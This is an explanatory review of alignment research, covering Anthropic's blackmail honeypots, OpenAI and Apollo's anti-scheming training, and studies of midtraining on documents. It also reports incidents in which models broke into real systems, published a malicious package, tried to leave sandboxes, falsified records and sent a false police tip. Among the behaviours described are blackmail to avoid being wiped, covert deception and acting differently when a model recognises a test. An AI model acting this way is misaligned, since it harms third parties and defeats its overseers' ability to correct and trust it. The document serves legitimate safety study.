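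An assistant may behave better than a guard model in cases its training data doesn't cover. A guard model that can't detect extreme flattery has a gap in its training labels, but such a gap doesn't make an assistant flatter users. Guard models learn from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, while an assistant in SFT usually learns to write good answers in full. Those answers can include reasons that apply to new cases, which a label of safe or unsafe doesn't provide.

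MOOD's jailbreak results probably apply best to assistants, because assistants and guard models both have to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. For the other failures, MOOD provides stronger evidence that a narrow safety dataset can leave large gaps than it does about where an assistant's gaps will be. Developers report gains from using varied safety environments in RL, but they usually cannot exclude whole kinds of failure from training as cleanly as MOOD does. A direct test would train an assistant and a guard model on the same restricted data and compare them on the same held-out failures.

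## Developers' reports on their own safety training

A company that trains an assistant can retrain it on different safety data, which outsiders usually cannot do. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, describes a series of such experiments, which began when Anthropic's models blackmailed people in tests.

### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

The experiments use three honeypot evaluations. In the first, the model has the goal of serving American interests and is assigned to read and answer a company's emails. The emails reveal that a man called Kyle is about to have the model wiped, with approval from the top of the company, and that he is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe. Of the other two evaluations, one gives the model a chance to sabotage research and the other gives it a chance to frame somebody for crimes.

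In May 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reported that the new model chose blackmail in 84% of runs of one such test, even when told that its replacement would have similar values. Kutasov and colleagues report that its rate reached 96% in Anthropic's later tests. Most of their SFT experiments use Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same family, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across the three evaluations. Anthropic had pretrained Sonnet 4 before publishing the scenarios, so its pretraining data can't have included descriptions of them.

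### Three explanations for the failures

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might not have covered situations like these, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

Anthropic's researchers now think a gap in Claude 4's safety training data is largely responsible for the model's blackmail in evaluations. Almost all the data were chats without tools, whereas the evaluations have the model act on its own with tools. To see how the safety training affected this behaviour, the researchers ran a scaled-down version of it on a smaller, Haiku-class model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. If the safety data had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen.

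In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high with the name Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, so it had less effect when the model wrote as a different one.

Better safety data lowered the misalignment rate, as did training the base model on stories about well-behaved AIs, and later RL did not undo these gains. These results are weaker evidence about what caused the misalignment, because both remedies could have worked whatever the cause. The experiments also do little to rule out side effects from other training. The scaled-down run concentrated on safety data, and the later RL runs used only environments that target harmlessness. Neither included large-scale RL on coding and similar tasks, the most likely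 source of such side effects.

The Decoder reported that Opus 4's safety data had a gap because Anthropic had accidentally left out a dataset meant to stop the model from following dangerous instructions in system prompts.

### Refusals with and without reasons

The researchers first tried training on scenarios very similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. The researchers then sampled the model's own responses and used a judge to keep those in which the assistant did not choose the unethical option, which left about 10,000 transcripts. SFT on these lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model, which scores answers in Anthropic's RL, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was no better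 than Claude at judging how an assistant should behave in such situations.

Next, they added an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers and removed it before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and within established rules, argue against rules it found unjust, and leave final decisions to humans. Other versions contained only one of these elements, such as honesty or deference.

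Two of the training answers illustrate the difference. The assistant does the right thing in both, but it considers its obligations at any length only in the one written with the best instruction. In the answer written without an added instruction, an assistant that helps repair boats dwells on the damage a rival AI has caused, then declines to sabotage that AI. In the other, an assistant has the chance to falsify performance data. It notes that this would be deception, agrees that the humans are judging it by an unfair measure, and decides to object through the proper channels.

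| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, correct decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, correct decisions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, since they got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set.

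The answers also differed in how likely the model was to write them without extra instructions. The plain refusals were selected from what the model already tended to write. Answers written under an extra instruction become less probable once it is removed, so training on them changes the model more. Training on equally improbable answers that contain no ethical reasoning could separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of this larger change.

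Another variant suggests that unfamiliarity does matter. The researchers trained the model on highly aligned answers preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing, and they report that this reduced misalignment more. This is inoculation prompting in reverse. The prompt makes good answers more surprising, so the model learns more from them.

### Advice to users who face dilemmas

The last row of the table comes from a dataset that Kutasov and colleagues call "difficult advice". Here the dilemma is the user's, who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight and asks the assistant what to do. The assistant only has to give good advice in a chat, whereas in the tests it has to act.

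The researchers built the dataset in six steps, using Sonnet 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove:

1. They split Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended character, into sections.
2. For each section, they generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
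3. Claude drafted the prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it.
5. Claude answered it, with a temporary system prompt that encouraged answers in line with the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

In one example, the user designs cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that would affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers exploit the delay. The user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to name a number, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are responsible for it. It suggests letting the system take easily reversible measures immediately while keeping human approval for drastic ones, and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

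The guidance for the fourth step is mostly about variety and realism. The researchers complained that too many system prompts began with "You are", that some prompts listed abilities the model could detect it didn't have, and that users introduced themselves by name and wrote long, tidy messages.

After training on 3 million tokens of difficult advice, Sonnet 4 did as well on the honeypots as it had with 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to them. A model that blackmails Kyle often admits that its plan could count as blackmail but puts its goal first. After this training, the model considered five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted the wipe because the company had decided on it legitimately. The model already knew what blackmail was, so the training changed how it weighed its goal against other considerations.

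Kutasov and colleagues then removed steps from the pipeline one at a time. When they skipped improving the prompts, the misalignment rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite of the answers, it was 19%, hardly better than before any training. The second result is the report's clearest evidence on response quality, because only the answers changed. It doesn't show which property of the answers mattered, since a rewrite guided by the constitution could alter their reasoning, length, tone and deference to humans.

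The 19% also complicates the earlier finding about added instructions. Answers written under a good temporary instruction brought the rate down to about 3% in the similar scenarios, but in the advice dataset, answers written under a temporary instruction had almost no effect until Claude rewrote them. Perhaps answers have to be better when the training situations are less like the test, or perhaps 3 million tokens are too few for mediocre answers to make a difference.

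The comparison between the two datasets is harder to interpret than the ablation. The advice set was smaller and less like the tests, but its answers had also gone through an extra rewrite, so the 28-fold reduction in data could come mostly from better answers. Applying the same rewrite to 3 million tokens of the scenarios that resemble the tests would show whether it matters who faces the dilemma.

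The advice dataset differs from the tests in task and setting, but the two are still related. The researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked it for relevant principles. The power-grid example is also about human control over automated systems. The result therefore shows that a principle can carry over from giving advice to taking action. Sonnet 4 had already been through safety training, so training on good answers may have extended a behaviour it already showed in chats, as in the realignment experiments of Askin and colleagues.

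### Low scores after training on similar tests

Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the similar scenarios did not improve the results on this assessment, even with the larger set. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

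A model trained on scenarios like those in a test can pass it by learning only to resist temptation in stories of that kind. After such training, a low rate of misbehavior on the test provides little evidence about how the model behaves in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, but they see blackmail as a symptom of something broader.

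Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail evaluation brought the blackmail rate of Sonnet 4.5, a released model, close to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many ways besides this dataset, so the comparison is only suggestive. The experimental models are better evidence because they are all based on Sonnet 4.

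Kutasov and colleagues said in May 2026 that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to those in the evaluation, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of good generalisation than the same score from a later model.

### Unused tools and varied system prompts

If missing tools caused the failure, adding them to the safety data should help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by running RL on Sonnet 4's base model after some initial supervised training. Their standard environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak with a short system prompt or none. To make the new environments, they kept the users' messages and added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances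 that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The tools were useless for the task, and a human user was always present, so the new environments still looked very different from the honeypots.

Models trained on a mix of plain and augmented environments improved faster on the honeypots than models trained only on plain ones. The report's introduction calls this effect substantial, while the section on the experiment calls it small but significant. The second description is the safer one to rely on.

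This is close to a direct test of coverage, since the requests stayed the same. As in the Sokoban experiments of Lin and colleagues, varying a part of the prompt that had always looked alike changed how the model behaved in new settings. But the tools and system prompts changed together, so the experiment does not show that the tools caused the improvement. A system prompt that contains an excuse for a harmful request makes the decision harder, and practice on harder decisions could improve the honeypot scores without any tools. Two more runs, one with only the tools and one with only the system prompts, would show how much each contributes.

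All these results come from Anthropic's own models, training pipeline and tests. The experiments mainly cover Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models. Anthropic applied the methods to every model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but it has no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Kutasov and colleagues add that other companies, with different base models, may get different results.

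It is also less certain that the tests are new to later models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 check a draft of one of the company's assessments against internal records. One criticism that Anthropic published was that some evaluations had leaked into training data. The article doesn't connect this with the honeypots.

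### Anti-scheming training at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a similar idea with Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

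OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read a set of written principles and reason about them before it acts. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception. They require the model to assume a violation when it is unsure, to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. They also forbid exceptions for unfamiliar situations, which explicitly excludes the narrower rule "be honest only in situations like the training ones". A varied dataset would exclude that rule through examples.

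Apollo built the training environments. Different researchers built the test environments, with different methods and for different uses, so that the models could not succeed merely by recognising the training tasks. The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction.

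The effect was much smaller on conversations that resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT, where the training reduced the deception rate from 31.4% to 14.2%. A typical example is claiming to have improved a user's code without having done so. OpenAI measured deception in these conversations differently and warns against comparing the two reductions directly, but it also says it does not fully understand why the improvement was not larger.

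One possible reason is that models behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being tested and rarer when they inserted such passages. Both anti-scheming training and ordinary RL for other abilities made the models' reasoning mention tests more often. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore disappear when nothing suggests to a model that it is being tested, though OpenAI does not estimate how much.

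The models still had rare but serious failures. The Decoder reports that they sometimes cited the anti-scheming rules correctly and took a covert action anyway. In other cases they misquoted the rules to justify their actions, or claimed that a goal made deception necessary. A model can therefore learn to reason about principles without always acting on them, which is a reason to be cautious about judging Claude's improvement by its reasoning alone.

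The study's tests are stronger than Anthropic's because other researchers built the test environments and the tests covered many more situations. However, the study provides less evidence about which part of the training worked. Comparing rates before and after training does not separate the effect of the written principles from that of practice in the environments, and OpenAI does not report a comparison like Anthropic's between rewritten and original answers.

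Anthropic's scores may also depend on whether models recognise that they are being tested. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the anti-scheming study, reports that Sonnet 4.5 recognised this in 54 to 80% of cases. Its low blackmail rate could therefore be due to training on similar scenarios, recognising the test, or both.

### Unauthorised actions by later models

In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were doing hacking exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

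In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register an account and made a great effort to get one. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

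Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and revised this view. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

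The main evidence comes from rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts. When the researchers added clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck in the original run, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

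Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situations. In the first, a model is given a hacking exercise that it cannot solve within the permitted limits. The researchers counted the runs in which it took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. In the second, the model is given an ordinary programming task that it cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

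| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model in both situations, although by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Both 4.6 models predate the claim of perfect blackmail scores, so a model can score perfectly on that test and still overstep its limits in half the runs of another test. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that the zero rate applies only to their current tests.

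These percentages are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the language model directing the simulation steers the tested model toward bad behaviour, and the tasks are impossible to complete within the rules. In every run with severe harm, the tested model had also written, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Whether the safety data had a gap corresponding to this one in the tests is unknown, because Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from RL but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment environments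 to RL reduced it on a held-out test, and Anthropic suggests that this may partly explain why its newest models do better.

Anthropic also hypothesizes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that RL environments in which a model can earn rewards by cheating contributed to the incidents. In April 2026, the company froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. Two months earlier, it had undone three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had picked up this habit in environments whose prompts did mention one.

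To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, this model attacked in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models in the table attacked in any run. The experiment shows that flawed rewards can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the incidents, and Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the sole cause.

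Other failures have emerged since the blackmail results improved. In simulated deployments, Anthropic found agents that altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes further cases involving live websites, which Anthropic considers much less serious than the hacking incidents. In one, Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation after the public tool returned an error.

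Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. According to Anthropic, the transcript suggests that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months later.

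## Experiments on training with documents

Some of the texts that Anthropic used to train models not to blackmail were articles about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters. These were documents rather than chats, and the model learns to predict them as it would a web page. If a model falls back on its pretraining prior wherever safety training gave it no guidance, new documents about AIs might improve that prior.

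Documents might also change what the model learns from later chats. The invented refusal dataset fits both a broad rule, "refuse harmful requests", and a narrow one limited to chats without tools. Suppose the model had first read magazine articles in which the assistant has a command line, receives an order to break into an account and declines. The broad rule might then be the easier one to learn. For an ideal learner that weighs rule A against rule B,

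odds of A after the chats = odds of A before the chats × P(chats | A) ÷ P(chats | B).

When both rules fit the chats equally well, the fraction is 1, and the chats do not change the odds set by the documents. Finetuning does not calculate these odds, so the formula is only a guide. It suggests that documents should matter most when both rules fit the chats about equally well, and much less when one rule fits them better.

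### Texts about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a midtraining stage, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI. For two others, they added 5.5 billion tokens (about 1%) of synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and similar texts about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in the texts for one of these models and badly in the texts for the other.

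The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For each of the 2,671 questions they derived from articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any chat training.

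| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the first model may have had little preference, and the rise to 51% is small. The documents about aligned AIs produced a clear preference that carried over to the textbook scenarios, although those questions have the same form, with one harmful option and one harmless one.

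All four models then went through SFT and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, while the model trained with aligned documents chose it on 9%. The model trained with misaligned documents also chose it less often than the unfiltered model.

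Developers may not need to add the documents from the start of training. In another run, Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of aligned documents during the last 1% of the base model's training. After chat training, this model's misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on ten times as many of these tokens throughout. The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points.

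The study has no RL stage and does not test tool use, which models of this size handle poorly. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers ran each variant only once.

### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues tested stronger models on honeypots. They first trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, then on a general set of chats. This model misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots than one trained only on the chats. A larger training set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is not comparable with the 22% for Sonnet 4, because the 22% is an average over three tests for a model with full safety training.

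None of the stories was written to resemble the honeypots. One set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) shows AI characters with what the researchers call good mental health. The characters set boundaries, deal with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes their thoughts as they decide what to do. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

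The comparison model in the first experiment did not go through the document stage. A control model trained on stories about other subjects would show how much of the gain comes from the good conduct in the stories, and one trained on stories about badly behaved AIs would show whether the conduct has to be good.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on documents with training on chats. They had Claude turn each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats and invented fewer claims about it. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents because they learned most facts that way in pretraining. A chat answer full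 of unfamiliar facts could teach the model that the assistant makes things up on this subject.

That comparison measured knowledge of the constitution and stated values, not conduct in the honeypots. Across the experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved both scores. After the training, the models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and even Opus 4.5 still does.

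To see whether the gains would last, the researchers trained four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model with RL on harmlessness tasks. Before RL, one version had only general SFT. The other three were first trained on the constitution documents and then had general SFT, SFT on harmlessness, or SFT on questions about the model's values. The advantage from documents and good chats persisted through RL. However, this RL rewarded the kind of conduct the documents describe, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that documents would protect a model whose RL environments reward cheating.

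### Cheese preferences with two explanations

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested directly whether documents change what a model learns from later chats. A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave. Their simplest experiment had four steps:

1. They wrote two specs that explain the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, in different ways. One spec attributes them to a preference for affordable things, the other to a preference for American things.
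2. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents about the first spec, and another copy on documents about the second.
3. They finetuned both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant expresses these cheese preferences.
4. They asked both models about subjects that the chats had not covered.

The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats helped instill the values even though they were only about cheese.

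Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. Documents praising affordability might make a model favour cheap things whatever chats come next. To separate this from an effect on how the model learns from the chats, they calculated

[T(documents and chats) − T(chats only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)],

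where T is how strongly the model shows the value in question. A positive result means that the documents had more effect when the cheese chats followed. Of twelve results (six models and two values), six were significantly positive, one was marginal and five were not significant. For Llama, the figure was 0.16 for American values but −0.04 for affordability. Baines and colleagues ran each condition once and did not have all the original data, so some of the inconsistency may be noise. The effect seems to be real but less dependable than the original experiment suggested.

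### The same method on agentic misalignment

Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, followed by single-turn chats with aligned answers. In the tests, each model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to leak secrets or endanger an employee.

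| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Most of the improvement in Qwen2.5 depended on the documents, while the chats alone achieved most of it in Qwen3. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they measured 47.9% and 3.3% for Qwen2.5, but 14.0% and 10.7% for Qwen3, so the documents added only a small gain in the newer model.

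Training on documents also reduced how much chat data the models needed. Li and colleagues varied the chat data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, and the models trained on documents did better at every size. They matched the models trained without documents using 10 to 60 times less chat data, depending on the model and whether the chats included reasoning. When trained on the largest set of chats with reasoning, Qwen3 approached zero misalignment with or without documents, so this test doesn't establish whether documents still help when chat data is plentiful.

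The tests differ from the chats in format and setting, but they share a subject with the spec. A spec about fear of termination resembles a story about a model facing replacement much more than Anthropic's stories about ordinary conversations do. The result shows that a model can apply general advice about self-preservation to a new situation with tools. It is weaker evidence that documents improve behavior on subjects they do not discuss.

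To test what a spec should contain, Li and colleagues expanded a five-rule spec into two longer versions of equal length. One explains the values behind each rule, and the other divides the rules into many narrower ones. In finetuning data, these changes would correspond to better reasons and more coverage. Both versions reduced misalignment and what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with narrower rules. For Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with narrower rules.

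### Compassion for animals

Most of these experiments concern how AIs behave, a subject that ordinary safety training also covers. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals because safety training mostly ignores it. They generated documents resembling institutional reports, in which AI systems trained to be helpful and harmless also consider animal welfare. For comparison, they generated question-and-answer pairs with compassionate answers. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 examples of either the documents or the question-and-answer pairs, then on ordinary chats unrelated to animals. They tested the resulting models on ANIMA, their set of 26 open questions. A judge model scores each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it mentions likely harm to animals.

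| Unrelated chats afterwards | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large lead shrank to six points after 2,500 chats and was gone after 5,000. The first row also overstates the advantage of the format. The documents supplied about 5.1 million tokens for the model to learn from, while the answers supplied only 0.19 million, because they averaged 74 tokens each. Answers earn credit on ANIMA for discussing evidence, trade-offs and later effects, so a model that had learned to give short answers would lose points regardless of how much concern for animals it had learned. This may be why the second model's score rose after training on unrelated chats.

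Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for humans, whom the documents never mentioned, than models trained on documents about urban density. This difference was still significant after further chat training.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their result conflicts with that of Tice and colleagues, whose documents still had an effect after SFT. They suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they added documents to a model that had already learned to chat. But in another of their experiments they started from the base model, and ordinary SFT still greatly reduced compassion. The amount of text may also explain the difference, since even Tice and colleagues' smallest document set had about a hundred times as many tokens.

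### OpenAI's negative result

The main evidence against a broad effect comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three with SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. They left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents.

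Of the three models, the one trained on aligned documents did best on the two-option questions from Tice and colleagues, and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the original models had.

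The researchers then ran seven chat tests, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's model spec, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic, emergent misalignment and blackmail. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored similarly on five of them. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, while the other did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs that affect people's wellbeing. Both did at least as well on every test as the model trained without documents.

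The agentic tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. The model trained on aligned documents had the best results on the tests for log falsification and collusion between agents, and the worst on the test of checking long documents. The three models' average results across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

OpenAI trained each version once, so the differences on single tests may be due to chance. The negative result also applies to only one kind of document. But the tests cover a much wider range of situations than those in the positive studies, and the model had the same kind of reasoning training as current products.

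### The studies side by side

| Study | Documents | Amount (tokens) | Later training | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing well or badly in set scenarios | 0.5 to 5.5 billion | SFT and preference training, partly on safety | Two-option questions | 34% misaligned without added documents, 9% with aligned ones |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, stories about good AIs | From 14 million | General chats, then harmlessness RL in some runs | Honeypots | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |
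| Li and colleagues | A spec about self-preservation | 41 million | Chats with aligned answers | Email agent facing replacement | Down from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | AI systems that consider animals | 5 million | Unrelated chats | Open questions about animals | Large lead over question-and-answer pairs, gone after 5,000 chats |
| OpenAI | Same source as Tice and colleagues | 340 million | Reasoning SFT and RL, no safety training | Two-option questions, chats, agentic tasks | Clear near the documents, inconsistent in chats, none on average in agentic tasks |

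The amount of text does not explain the conflicting results, since OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues. OpenAI's findings differ less from those of Tice and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Both teams used documents from the same dataset and found effects in the same direction on the same questions, and Tice and colleagues ran no agentic tests. OpenAI's agentic results are harder to reconcile with those of Anthropic and of Li and colleagues.

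### Content of the documents

Each document that OpenAI used describes one decision in one scenario. The constitution documents, the stories and the self-preservation spec describe a character or a set of reasons that could apply to many decisions. The experiment with three specs supports this explanation, because explaining the rules reduced policy misuse while the training method stayed the same.

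Baines and colleagues offer evidence that examples in the documents matter too. They invented a shipping business in which the model assigns crews to trade runs according to a charter with seven clauses. The documents included all seven clauses, but the later chats demonstrated only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control trained on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents partly made up for the missing chats, but the gain shrank in both models when the researchers replaced worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions. This is discouraging for developers who hope that documents will cover situations nobody can demonstrate.

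The documents had less effect in another setting, a fictional version of the Python programming language. As chat finetuning went on, the models became less likely to use the rules that the chats left out.

### Chat training afterwards

Li and colleagues found that training on both documents and chats had a much larger effect than training on either alone. OpenAI used no chats that showed the intended character, so its model may have learned how aligned AIs behave without learning that it should behave that way itself. Anthropic's first experiment with stories suggests this isn't the full explanation, because its model improved even though only general chats followed the stories.

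Later chats can also undo the effect. Baines and colleagues trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about shipping clerks who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. They then finetuned both on 8,192 chats in which the two rules select the same crew. When a test forced a choice between the rules, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Replacing 164 of the chats (2%) with examples that favoured the opposite rule lowered these rates to 13% and 46%. In conversation, the first model endorsed the charter as readily as before.

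The odds formula makes this less surprising. With the 164 examples included, the cheapest-crew rule fits every chat, while the charter fits only 98% of them. If each conflicting example is ten times as likely under the cheapest-crew rule, ten such examples multiply its odds by ten billion. Errors in real data rarely all support one rival rule. But the documents' effect also weakened when 10% of the chats favoured the charter and 10% favoured the cheapest crew.

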